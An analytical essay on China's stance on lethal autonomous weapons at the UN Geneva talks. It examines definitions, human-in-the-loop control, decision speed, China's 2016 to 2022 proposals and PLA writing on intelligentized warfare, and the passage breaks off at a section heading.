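# China's Position on Autonomous Weapons and the Question of Human Control

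## Autonomous weapons, human control and the speed of decisions

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but still dispute the exact wording of the definition. China says it supports a treaty ban on them. Meanwhile, its armed forces plan for wars in which officers and software make decisions together at high speed. Some analysts worry that a one-party state, with fewer outside checks on its army, would give up human control for speed sooner than other states would. How serious that worry is depends partly on which weapons count as autonomous and on what "human control" means.

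### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, gives a working definition of autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates such a weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile". The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so it includes landmines. It excludes a missile that steers itself towards a target someone has already picked, because it considers only who or what selects the target and applies the force.

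A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a pilot watching a video feed chooses the target and releases the weapon, even if the aircraft holds its own course and height. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) counts remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous.

A warship's close-in defence gun shoots down missiles in the last few kilometres of their flight. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at an incoming object without human approval. The ICRC counts such guns as autonomous weapons, or as weapons with an autonomous mode, although navies have used them for decades with little controversy.

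A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, give the example of the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar transmissions. The crew that launches a Harpy chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a UN panel of experts that in 2021 described loitering munitions in Libya that needed no data link to an operator, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The quoted passage describes how the weapons were programmed and does not specify which strikes, if any, ran without an operator.

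Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A definition therefore has to rest either on what a weapon can do or on how its owner promises to use it. The experts' group in Geneva chose capability. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said in a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026 that neither the purpose of a weapon's design nor its primary function matters. He added that a weapon can fall outside the definition if the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation, but that it stays inside if they give it a category, such as all tanks, and it works out which objects belong.

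Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes whether to include "identify" alongside "select" and "engage" in the definition of autonomous weapons as one of the most debated issues of the week. Each added function narrows the definition, so including "identify" excludes weapons that leave identification to a person. By December 2025, the draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included all three verbs. China has argued for an even narrower definition based on five characteristics.

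### Degrees of human control

Human control is the ability of people to decide on, supervise and stop a use of force. Military writers usually sort it into three degrees:

- **In the loop:** a person approves each attack. The drone pilot is in the loop.
- **On the loop:** the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The crew of the defence gun in automatic mode is on the loop.
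- **Out of the loop:** no person can intervene. The crew that has launched a Harpy without a link back to it is out of the loop.

The ICRC reports that human operators now supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships where no civilians are present. It also sees these limits loosening as forces develop swarms and offensive loitering munitions.

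Governments that endorse "human control" may mean different degrees of it. Turkey accepted the experts' report in September 2026 on the understanding that the report did not require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Russia argued, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that human control matters for compliance with the law but that each state should choose its forms and methods. A government's promise of human control is therefore hard to assess until the government specifies whether people will approve attacks or only be able to stop them.

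Decision-support systems, which rank targets or propose plans while a person formally decides, raise a separate problem. The ICRC leaves them outside its definition of autonomous weapons, but the software shapes the choice before the person makes it. An officer who receives a list of five targets chooses among those five, and may never learn of the evidence that the program ranked low. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, writes that human agency in such a system "is not displaced, but it is conditioned". People also tend to trust a machine's suggestions more than they should. The experts' draft of December 2025 urged states to reduce this automation bias as far as possible.

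At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons matters a good deal for China because, according to Watson, decision support is more central to "intelligentized warfare", Chinese strategists' term for war shaped by artificial intelligence. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover most of this kind of warfare.

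### Why speed presses on the human step

Armed forces often describe combat as a repeating cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. The American air force colonel John Boyd devised this scheme, known by its initials as the OODA loop. On a warship, for example, the radar detects an object (observe). The crew and its computers work out what the object is and where it is heading (orient). Someone chooses whether to fire (decide), and the gun fires (act). The radar then tracks the result, and the cycle starts again. A side that completes the cycle faster can leave its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

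Better sensors and software shorten the time a force needs to observe, orient and act, but they do much less to speed up a person who has to read a screen, think and give an order. As the other steps get faster, the human step takes a growing share of the total time and starts to look like the obvious one to cut. These steps determine a force's cognitive speed, which is how fast it perceives, judges and decides. Cognitive speed is distinct from the speed of weapons, though faster weapons leave less time for judgement.

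Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a ship detects a missile 20 km away. The missile arrives in about 67 seconds at 300 metres per second, or about 22 seconds at 900 metres per second. If an officer needs 15 seconds to check the object and approve the shot, that takes about 22% of the available time against the slower missile and about 68% against the faster one. The radar, computer and gun need another 10 seconds to operate. The ship can then fire with about 42 seconds to spare against the slower missile, but the faster one hits about three seconds before the gun can fire.

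Removing the officer from the decision is one answer, but there are others. A sensor that detected the faster missile at 60 km would restore the full 67 seconds. The captain could also switch the gun to automatic mode and put the officer on the loop. The gun would then fire if the officer hesitated, instead of holding fire as it does with an officer in the loop. The officer would still have no more time to think. If the gun is ready after 10 seconds and the officer needs 15 to form a view, the officer will be too late to stop the first burst.

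The case for automation is strongest in missile defence, where the target is plainly military and the incoming missile's flight time sets the deadline. In an attack, the deadline usually comes from fear of what the enemy will do next. Watson describes targeting cycles that shrink from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds, and imagines a crisis in the Western Pacific in which software detects odd fleet movements, infers that missiles are about to launch and gives political leaders a list of responses with confidence scores. The software may be wrong, and the leaders have only minutes to decide whether to wait and risk losing the advantage or act and risk starting a war by mistake. The scenario is hypothetical and isn't evidence of how any government would behave, but it shows how political leaders, as well as weapon crews, can be pressed to decide quickly. Watson concludes that the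 advantage will go to forces that can regulate their tempo as well as raise it.

### What the law requires

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, bear most directly on autonomous weapons. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful.

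People must carry out these duties, and they need time and information to do so. With an autonomous weapon, their last chance may come when they activate it. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge before activation whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active. It reasons that each attack legally begins at activation, but acknowledges that views differ.

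The difficulty varies greatly with the target. In the ICRC's example, a weapon tuned to the sonar signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, whereas one that targets the utility trucks enemy soldiers use could easily strike civilians fleeing in similar trucks. People are harder still, because to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it to fire. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. Existing law does not explicitly contain either rule, and several military powers see no need for new ones.

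### How the Geneva talks work

The main forum for these arguments is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty that 128 states have joined. Five protocols contain its rules on particular kinds of weapon, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a ban on autonomous weapons would most naturally become a sixth. The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Group began work in 2017, and its latest mandate, reproduced by the United Nations (2025), was to formulate "by consensus" the elements of an instrument without prejudging its form.

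The parties decide by consensus rather than by vote, so any one of them can block a decision. The effect is visible in the Group's rolling text, which its chair revised between 2024 and 2026. The December 2025 version would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objects. That restriction was gone by August 2026, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called unsuccessfully for its return. It also urged states to keep a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

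States removed all four of those terms before adopting the final report in the early hours of 5 September, officially still the 4th because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. It also lists the removal of references to design and development, ethics, and any law beyond international humanitarian law. The final report kept a definition, an affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

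In November 2026 the parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with it. By then 70 of the 128 supported negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting through the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates such rules, but the successive drafts show the commitment weakening, whatever one's sympathies. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol became a proposal for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and by half past three the text only called for the parties to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

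The experts will report back in 2028, according to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026). In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The argument for consensus is that rules written without the main military powers might not restrain them, but requiring consensus also lets the most reluctant state set the pace.

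It also makes a government's sincerity hard to judge. A state can support a ban in Geneva at little risk if it expects another state to block it. This doesn't establish China's motives, but its support for a treaty has to be judged by the exact terms of that support and by what China's armed forces write, build and promise elsewhere.

Those forces are the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which is the army of the Chinese Communist Party rather than a state army in the usual sense. It takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which the Party leader, Xi Jinping, chairs. The two main questions are what China has committed itself to on autonomous weapons and whether its political system makes it more likely than other states to drop the human step from decisions when time is short.

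## What China proposed to ban, 2014 to 2022

China first spoke publicly about autonomous weapons on 30 May 2013, a year before the Geneva talks began, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), which records the work of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups. It later set out its position in papers from December 2016, April 2018, December 2021 and July 2022. A short speech by China in April 2018 led campaigners to count it among the states calling for a ban. The papers show more exactly which weapons it had in mind, and they are a very small class.

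### A protocol on use, 2016

China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* appeared in December 2016, after three years of informal expert meetings had produced no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. China wanted states to settle the definition before anything else, including how to measure levels of autonomy, how to distinguish autonomy from automation and remote control, and what part a person must play. It asked for a strict definition of the human role and rejected "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as too vague. The complaint was fair, since governments mean different things by human control, but China didn't offer a definition of its own.

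The rest of the 2016 paper is harsher about these weapons than what China wrote six years later. China doubted that they could tell soldiers from civilians, said they could not make proportionate decisions, and expected that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for what they did. It predicted that developing and using them would make wars cheaper and more frequent. The only advantage it acknowledged was that they suited missions under nuclear, biological or chemical threat. It did not think national weapons reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon is lawful, would solve the problem, because reviews differ from state to state and their findings are not binding. It therefore supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. Until there was a solution, it asked states to use such weapons cautiously, especially where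 civilians were at risk.

### The blinding-laser precedent

States adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as the CCW's fourth protocol in 1995, before any army had made regular use of such lasers. It prohibits using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and transferring them to anyone else, but not developing, making or storing them. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or damage an enemy's optical equipment, even if someone loses their sight as a side effect, so long as they take all feasible precautions to avoid it.

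This model helps explain why China speaks of "use". Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes the Convention and its protocols as banning or restricting the use of particular types of weapon, so a ban limited to use is the normal form there. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons. A government that wanted the strictest possible rule would have chosen a different model, but choosing this one isn't in itself evasive.

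The comparison with blinding lasers works less well for the weapons themselves. An inspector could learn a good deal about a laser's purpose from its power and optics. An autonomous drone may look identical to a piloted one, and a change of settings can let a drone that needed an operator's approval attack without it. If the law forbids only use, a state may build such drones in large numbers, train with them in both modes and decide whether to obey the law once fighting starts. Blinding lasers carry some of the same risk, but a laser built to blind people has few other uses, so a state has less reason to keep one.

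### April 2018: five characteristics and a speech

China submitted its second position paper for the Geneva talks a few days before the end of the experts' meeting of 9 to 13 April 2018. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the five characteristics by which the paper defined a lethal autonomous weapon:

1. Lethality: it carries enough explosive charge, or has other means, to kill.
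2. Autonomy: no person intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims whatever the conditions, the scenario or the target.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions and capabilities beyond what people expect.

Under this definition, a weapon that lacked any one of these characteristics was not a LAWS. Kania noted that a highly autonomous weapon would fall outside the definition if it could tell legitimate targets from others, or if it had a failsafe to shut it down after a malfunction. She compared the definition with the PLA's own dictionary of military terms, which in 2011 described an artificially intelligent weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. That entry doesn't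 require the weapon to be unstoppable or to learn, and a weapon that reliably distinguishes its targets falls outside the diplomats' definition because it isn't indiscriminate. The dictionary was seven years old by then and had a different purpose from a negotiating paper, so the two need not match, but the PLA had already described weapons that the diplomats' definition excluded.

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a critique of academic definitions, argues that mismatches of this kind, in which a definition covers something far from what people ordinarily mean, add confusion to an already confused debate. But China was not alone in setting a high bar. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) lists suggestions from the same week without naming the states behind them. The suggestions include a system that can understand a commander's higher-level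 intent, and one that enters "a complex adaptive self-learning mode" after launch. Delegates also disagreed over whether the definition should include the absence of a "stop button" and whether the talks should cover close-in defence guns.

Kania also noticed that the April paper dropped the support for a binding protocol that China had expressed in 2016. China wrote instead about the applicability of general legal norms, and warned against premises that "may impede the development of AI technology". Then on 13 April, the last day of the meeting, its delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems. France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel rejected negotiations on new law that week, leaving China as the only permanent member of the Security Council asking for a ban.

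The same day, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed China as one of four additions to its list of states calling for a ban, which now had 26 names. The campaign had also asked the Chinese delegation what the ban would cover, and told the meeting that China had confirmed its call was "limited to use only". In June, Wareham wrote in more detail that the delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, "but not development or production". The campaign marked this limit with an asterisk beside China's name in its country lists.

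The 2018 statement therefore covered only use. The explicit exclusion of development comes from the campaign's account of what the delegation told it, but the speech itself referred to use, as had the 2016 paper. The campaign's record of this limit is more credible because the campaign had an interest in presenting China's support as complete. For many campaigners, a ban limited to use loses much of its value. Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a founding member of the campaign, argued in 2022 that only stopping the development of these weapons would make people safe (Acheson (2022), *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, reporting on that year's July session).

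Kania called China's approach "strategic ambiguity." On the day of the speech, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, and she concluded that China's apparent commitment was unlikely to stop it from building autonomous weapons. Because the proposed ban covered only use, her conclusion follows even without the contest. The diplomats had openly told the campaign that their ban would not cover development, so the contest doesn't show that they were insincere.

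She also suggests, more speculatively, that China might have hoped to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about such weapons, without restraining itself. A government with that aim would need a ban narrow enough for it to accept, and the five characteristics provide one. But a government that sincerely feared runaway weapons and saw no harm in other autonomous weapons could have written the same list, so we can't infer China's motive from the text.

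### Military AI as a whole, 2021

Li Song, China's arms control ambassador, presented a broader paper on 13 December 2021, the day the Convention's sixth review conference opened. It covered military uses of AI in general, according to Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *China submits position paper on regulating military application of AI* (2021). The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reports that Li asked countries, "especially great powers", to show restraint in developing AI weapons, and opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority. China also called on states to follow humanitarian law and ethical norms when developing such weapons, and wanted closer oversight to limit their spread.

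Li asked for restraint in development, which China had not proposed to ban in 2018. But restraint is easy to endorse, because each state judges for itself whether it has shown enough. The language about superiority also resembles the complaints about American "hegemonism" that Kania had found in China's statements on cyberspace. China had made those complaints without holding back its own offensive cyber programmes. China's *Working paper* (2025) still lists the earlier paper among the country's contributions to regulating military AI.

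The conference also gave the Group of Governmental Experts a new mandate to consider proposals and possible measures, "taking into account the example of existing protocols within the Convention" (Anand and Puscas, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). China responded the following summer with the same example it had used in 2016.

### The 2022 working paper

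The *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022, UN document number WP.6) is China's most detailed proposal from these years. Delegates discussed it in Geneva on 25 July 2022, and the published version is dated 9 August. The first four paragraphs cover military AI generally, and paragraphs 5 to 15 cover autonomous weapons.

China begins by asking the experts, in paragraph 5, to concentrate on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload", because much of the underlying technology also has civilian uses and a broader discussion would bring more disagreement and fewer results. Paragraph 6 adds that straying from lethality would go against the goal of the Convention. This is hard to reconcile with the precedent China invokes later in the same paper, since blinding lasers maim without killing. According to Acheson, Canada raised a related concern in the July session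 that an emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons to be produced and used.

In paragraph 7, China says autonomy makes forces less dependent on people and outside resources and helps weapons adapt and survive. It would regulate weapons by scenario and degree of autonomy, and sees no humanitarian concern when the autonomy is outside the "killing chain", giving the example of a drone that gathers intelligence. But in paragraph 9 it names observation as the first link in that chain. A drone that only photographs vehicles harms nobody, but software that marks one of them as a target performs part of an attack. Such software seems to raise no concern under paragraph 7, even though paragraph 9 places it in the killing chain. This ambiguity matters for decision-support systems, because the PLA's plans for intelligentized warfare rely on them more than on autonomous weapons.

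In paragraph 8, China asks the experts to distinguish remote-controlled weapons from automatic and autonomous ones, offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people. These distinctions are sensible, but China attaches no legal consequence to any of them. The last one would matter a great deal legally to the ICRC, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

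In paragraph 9, China uses the decision cycle to argue against general bans. It divides the killing chain into observation, orientation, decision and action, and reasons that a weapon with autonomy at certain links will not necessarily strike indiscriminately. General prohibitions or restrictions could therefore, in its view, undermine legitimate defence and even the peaceful use of technology. The premise is true. If a ship's radar tracks incoming aircraft by itself while an officer decides whether to fire, the radar's autonomy needs no ban. But a weapon with autonomy in both decision and action selects and strikes a target by itself, which makes it autonomous under the ICRC's definition. China's argument does not count against a strict rule that covers only those two links.

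In paragraph 10, China then proposes that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Paragraph 11 repeats the 2018 characteristics almost word for word, with "indiscriminate killing" in place of "indiscriminate effect". In 2018 these characteristics determined which weapons counted as LAWS, but in 2022 they describe only the unacceptable ones, so China now recognises other autonomous weapons and accepts that states should regulate them.

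In paragraph 12, China asks for a ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics". It says the international community "could consider following the example of" the laser protocol and work towards a legal instrument. China also encourages more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, an admission that neither is yet easy to measure. The paragraph refers to prohibiting "such weapons systems" without the word "use", which gives some grounds for arguing that China had moved beyond its 2018 position. However, the reference to the laser protocol, which covers only use and transfer, suggests that it had not.

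Paragraph 13 describes the acceptable weapons that states could keep. These may have a "high degree of autonomy" provided that they are "always under human control". China explains this as meaning that people can use the weapons in a secure, reliable and manageable way and suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution. China does not require anyone to approve an attack, so a person on the loop who can stop the weapon would satisfy the paragraph. The paragraph also does not make clear who judges proportionality, a judgement that China had said in 2016 such machines could not make.

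China would leave the safeguards for these acceptable weapons to each country. In paragraph 14 it supports regulation in tiers and categories, but lets countries choose the measures and how to apply them "based on their own national situation". Other states would learn about these measures through workshops, case studies and exchanges of practice. In paragraph 15 it asks for self-restraint in research and development, human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, and training for the people who build and use it. China suggests that states consider drawing up ethical norms as a priority, and expects countries to observe national or regional ones. It proposes no inspections and no duty to report. In 2016 China complained that national reviews vary and bind nobody, and the same complaint would apply to this arrangement.

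### Five weapons under the Chinese test

Many possible weapons fall outside both China's proposed ban and its description of acceptable weapons. China wants to discuss only lethal weapons, so lethality is constant. Each of the other four characteristics can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. The ban covers only the combination in which all four are present. Paragraph 13 covers at most two, because an acceptable weapon must be under control, stoppable and able to comply with the rule of distinction, so only evolution can vary. The other 13 combinations don't clearly belong to either category. Some of them could not be built, but others are ordinary, such as a munition that attacks only radars and cannot be recalled.

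The table applies the test to five examples, all lethal. The details of each are assumptions, and different ones would change some answers.

| Weapon | No human control during the whole task | No way to stop it | Indiscriminate killing | Evolution beyond expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that hunts radars, with a working abort link | No | No | No | No | Outside the ban; acceptable |
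| The same munition after the enemy jams the link | Arguable: a person chose the area and type of target before launch | Yes, while the jamming lasts | No | No | Outside the ban, but nobody can suspend it "at any time" |
| Ship's defence gun in automatic mode, under supervision | No | No, although the first burst may come too soon | No | No | Outside the ban; acceptable |
| Drone swarm that shares out targets, with one recall command | No, if an operator can follow what it does | No, if the command reaches every drone | Depends on the target profile | No, unless it learns in flight | Outside the ban; acceptable only if the recall works and the drones can tell targets apart |
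| Weapon that retrains its own target recognition in the field, with a stop command | No | No | Not at first, but learning may change this | Yes | Outside the ban; doubtful whether it counts as reliable and manageable |

None of the five falls under the ban. The self-learning weapon comes closest. Even if its owners removed the stop command and the supervising operator, the ban would not cover it unless it also killed regardless of target, rather than attacking only what it recognised as enemy soldiers.

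The jammed munition is the more realistic problem, because jamming is an ordinary part of war and a common reason for giving a weapon autonomy. If China's phrase "at any time" is read literally, a munition leaves the acceptable category as soon as its link fails, and a force following paragraph 13 would have to make the weapon break off its attack when it lost contact. A looser reading requires only that the designers provided a means of stopping it. China did not explain which it meant. Delegates had discussed the same difficulty in 2018, and according to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, some wanted a communication link between commanders and the weapon "even if intermittent", which would not satisfy the literal reading.

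The gun shows the opposite weakness, since it passes because a supervisor can switch it off, even if a missile arrives too fast for anyone to do so. Paragraph 13 does not specify how much time a person must have to intervene or what they must know about the target.

Delegates at the April 2018 meeting also heard about an underwater vessel under development, equipped with sonar, torpedoes and a ship registry. It was meant to recognise civilian ships and withhold or divert its torpedoes from them. Its presenters said it would improve compliance with the law, according to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts. If the vessel worked as described and its commanders could not reach it once it was submerged, it would select and sink warships without anyone able to supervise or stop it. China's proposed ban would not apply, because the vessel discriminates between its targets and need not learn anything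 new at sea.

### What the ban would add to existing law

A ban this narrow may cover nothing that the law doesn't already forbid. A weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, and one of them is that it kills regardless of the target. The rule of distinction already forbids the use of a weapon that nobody can direct at a military objective, and the other four conditions can only narrow that class. Commanders also have little reason to want such a weapon, since one that kills regardless of the target and develops beyond its makers' expectations would threaten the side that launched it.

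Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, makes a similar criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He calls China's threshold a "remarkably narrow line" that did not change through the experts' sessions of 2025, and points out that weapons well outside the ban could still break the law, for instance by mistaking civilians for combatants in cluttered surroundings. He is less exact in saying that China demands "meaningful human control". China rejected that phrase in 2016 and wrote only of "human control" in 2022.

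A treaty that repeats existing law can still be useful. Governments disagreed about whether the general rules already outlawed blinding lasers until the 1995 protocol settled the matter for the states that joined it. A similar protocol on autonomous weapons would stop a government from approving a banned weapon in its own national review, closing a gap China had complained about in 2016. It could also forbid transfers. China was not the only state open to the criticism that its proposal repeated existing law. Acheson reports that in the July 2022 session, Canada told seven European states that a passage in their paper about weapons unable to comply with humanitarian law described an existing obligation, not a new commitment. But a ban brings these benefits only if someone wants to build the weapon, and few would want to build the one on China's list.

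Under paragraph 11, the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon should "include but not limited to" the five listed. This allows the list to change but leaves unclear whether additions would widen or narrow the ban. China's defenders could argue that other weapons may also count as unacceptable, perhaps because they have a different dangerous feature, so the ban could grow. But the wording also allows a reading in which a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, so each addition would make the ban narrower.

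When Canada asked about lethality, the Chinese delegation insisted that the five features had to go together and that none could be singled out, according to Acheson. This agrees with paragraph 12 and makes the broad reading hard to maintain for the treaty ban. The open wording might still support a claim that a weapon with three or four of the features is unacceptable in a weaker sense, to be dealt with outside the treaty, but the paper contains no rule for such a weapon.

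Chinese delegates to the experts' group did not accept that their definition was narrow. In interviews for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023), they said they expected rapid technical progress to soon produce weapons with no human oversight at all, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. On this view, weapons that fit the definition are an approaching danger, and states should ban them early, as they did blinding lasers.

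The interviews are useful evidence of how the delegates explained themselves, although diplomats have an obvious reason to defend their government's text. The delegates' answer also addresses only part of the criticism. Weapons without human oversight may well be coming, as they forecast, but at most two of the five characteristics concern oversight. The forecast would justify a ban on weapons that nobody can supervise or stop, but it doesn't explain why a weapon should escape that ban because it picks its targets carefully or has stopped learning.

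Qiao-Franco and Bode consider the definition narrow and find "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of how people and machines should share control. They trace its ambivalence to competing practices in the economy, science, defence and diplomacy. Kania instead sees the ambiguity as serving a purpose. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson take a view closer to hers in *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (2026). They studied official, military and academic writing in China and found that the country uses ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation against national security. Both explanations may be partly right, since a compromise between ministries can survive because it proves convenient. Kania published her criticism of the five characteristics in April 2018. Four years later, China kept them and confirmed in the session that a weapon must have all five to meet the definition,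 so by then at least the narrowness was deliberate.

Acheson reports that by July 2022 most states in the Group favoured prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. The seven European states, among them France and Germany, wanted to outlaw lethal systems "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". That test does not require that the weapon learn or kill indiscriminately, so it could cover more weapons than China's proposal. It is still fairly narrow, because a jammed munition launched on an officer's orders arguably remains within a chain of command.

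Eight states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a draft sixth protocol that would apply to all emerging technologies in the area of autonomous weapons, as Anand and Puscas describe. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed non-binding principles and good practices, and Russia denied that new rules were needed. China was more willing than the United States or Russia to accept a binding treaty, but only for a class of weapons it would lose almost nothing by giving up.

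China has since made its support for a binding instrument conditional, telling the UN in October 2025 that it supported negotiating one "when the conditions are mature" and after states reach consensus on the weapons' characteristics and the scope of regulation. The November 2026 agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, Channel NewsAsia reported, so the protocol that China first proposed in 2016 still does not exist.

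## What Chinese military writers say about speed and the human role, 2016 to 2026

China's diplomats wrote in 2022 that acceptable autonomous weapons would always remain under human control, but they left open which decisions people would still make. Chinese officers, military academics and defence engineers have publicly debated that question since at least 2016, mostly in the PLA's newspaper and journals. Their articles show which answers the PLA allows its own people to defend and how much weight those people give to speed, but the articles are not orders and often contradict one another.

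### How intelligentized warfare became official language

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanized forces fight with tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatized forces connect these machines so that commanders can find targets, strike precisely and disrupt the enemy's chain of command. Intelligentized forces add AI, which processes information and helps decide how to act on it. Masafumi Iida, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, reports that the PLA's National Defense University uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for fighting that relies mainly on AI.

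The idea predates the recent excitement about AI. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the same university, published a book on it in the early 2000s, according to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017). He returned to the subject in January 2016 in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, when the United States was trying to preserve its military lead through AI and robotics. Two months later AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Scholars from the PLA's leading academies held a workshop on what the match meant for military command. The following year, a commentary in PLA Daily compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

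Go is an easier problem for software than war is. Both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of practice games against itself. A commander sees only part of a battlefield, through reports that the enemy is trying to falsify. Some PLA writers were cautious early on, and in September 2017 two of them called for "cool thinking" about AI.

The term "intelligentization" entered official language gradually. In its 2015 defence white paper, China told the PLA to prepare for "informatized local wars". In October 2017 Xi Jinping used his speech to the Party congress to urge the PLA to speed up intelligentization (Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*). The 2019 white paper described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon", and the five-year plan that began in 2021 called for mechanization, informatization and intelligentization to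 advance together. In March 2026 a military spokesman included intelligentization among the priorities for defence spending for the first time, according to Guo (2026), in *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Guo also quotes a military expert, Zhang Junshe, who judged that the PLA had largely completed mechanization but had only just begun intelligentization. On 30 July Xi told the Politburo that the PLA should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system" (Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, citing the state news agency Xinhua).

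These statements set a direction and attract money, but they don't settle how the PLA would fight. Bresnick found in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and kept the definitions deliberately vague. Chinese authors also disagree about how new such a war would be. Some expect a revolution comparable to the arrival of gunpowder, while Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College called it the highest form of informatized warfare. Iida suggests that the disagreement comes partly from different forecasts about AI. Writers who expect machines to match or surpass human intelligence soon will expect a different kind of war from those who expect slow progress and see AI as an assistant to human officers.

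### Who first wrote about a battlefield singularity

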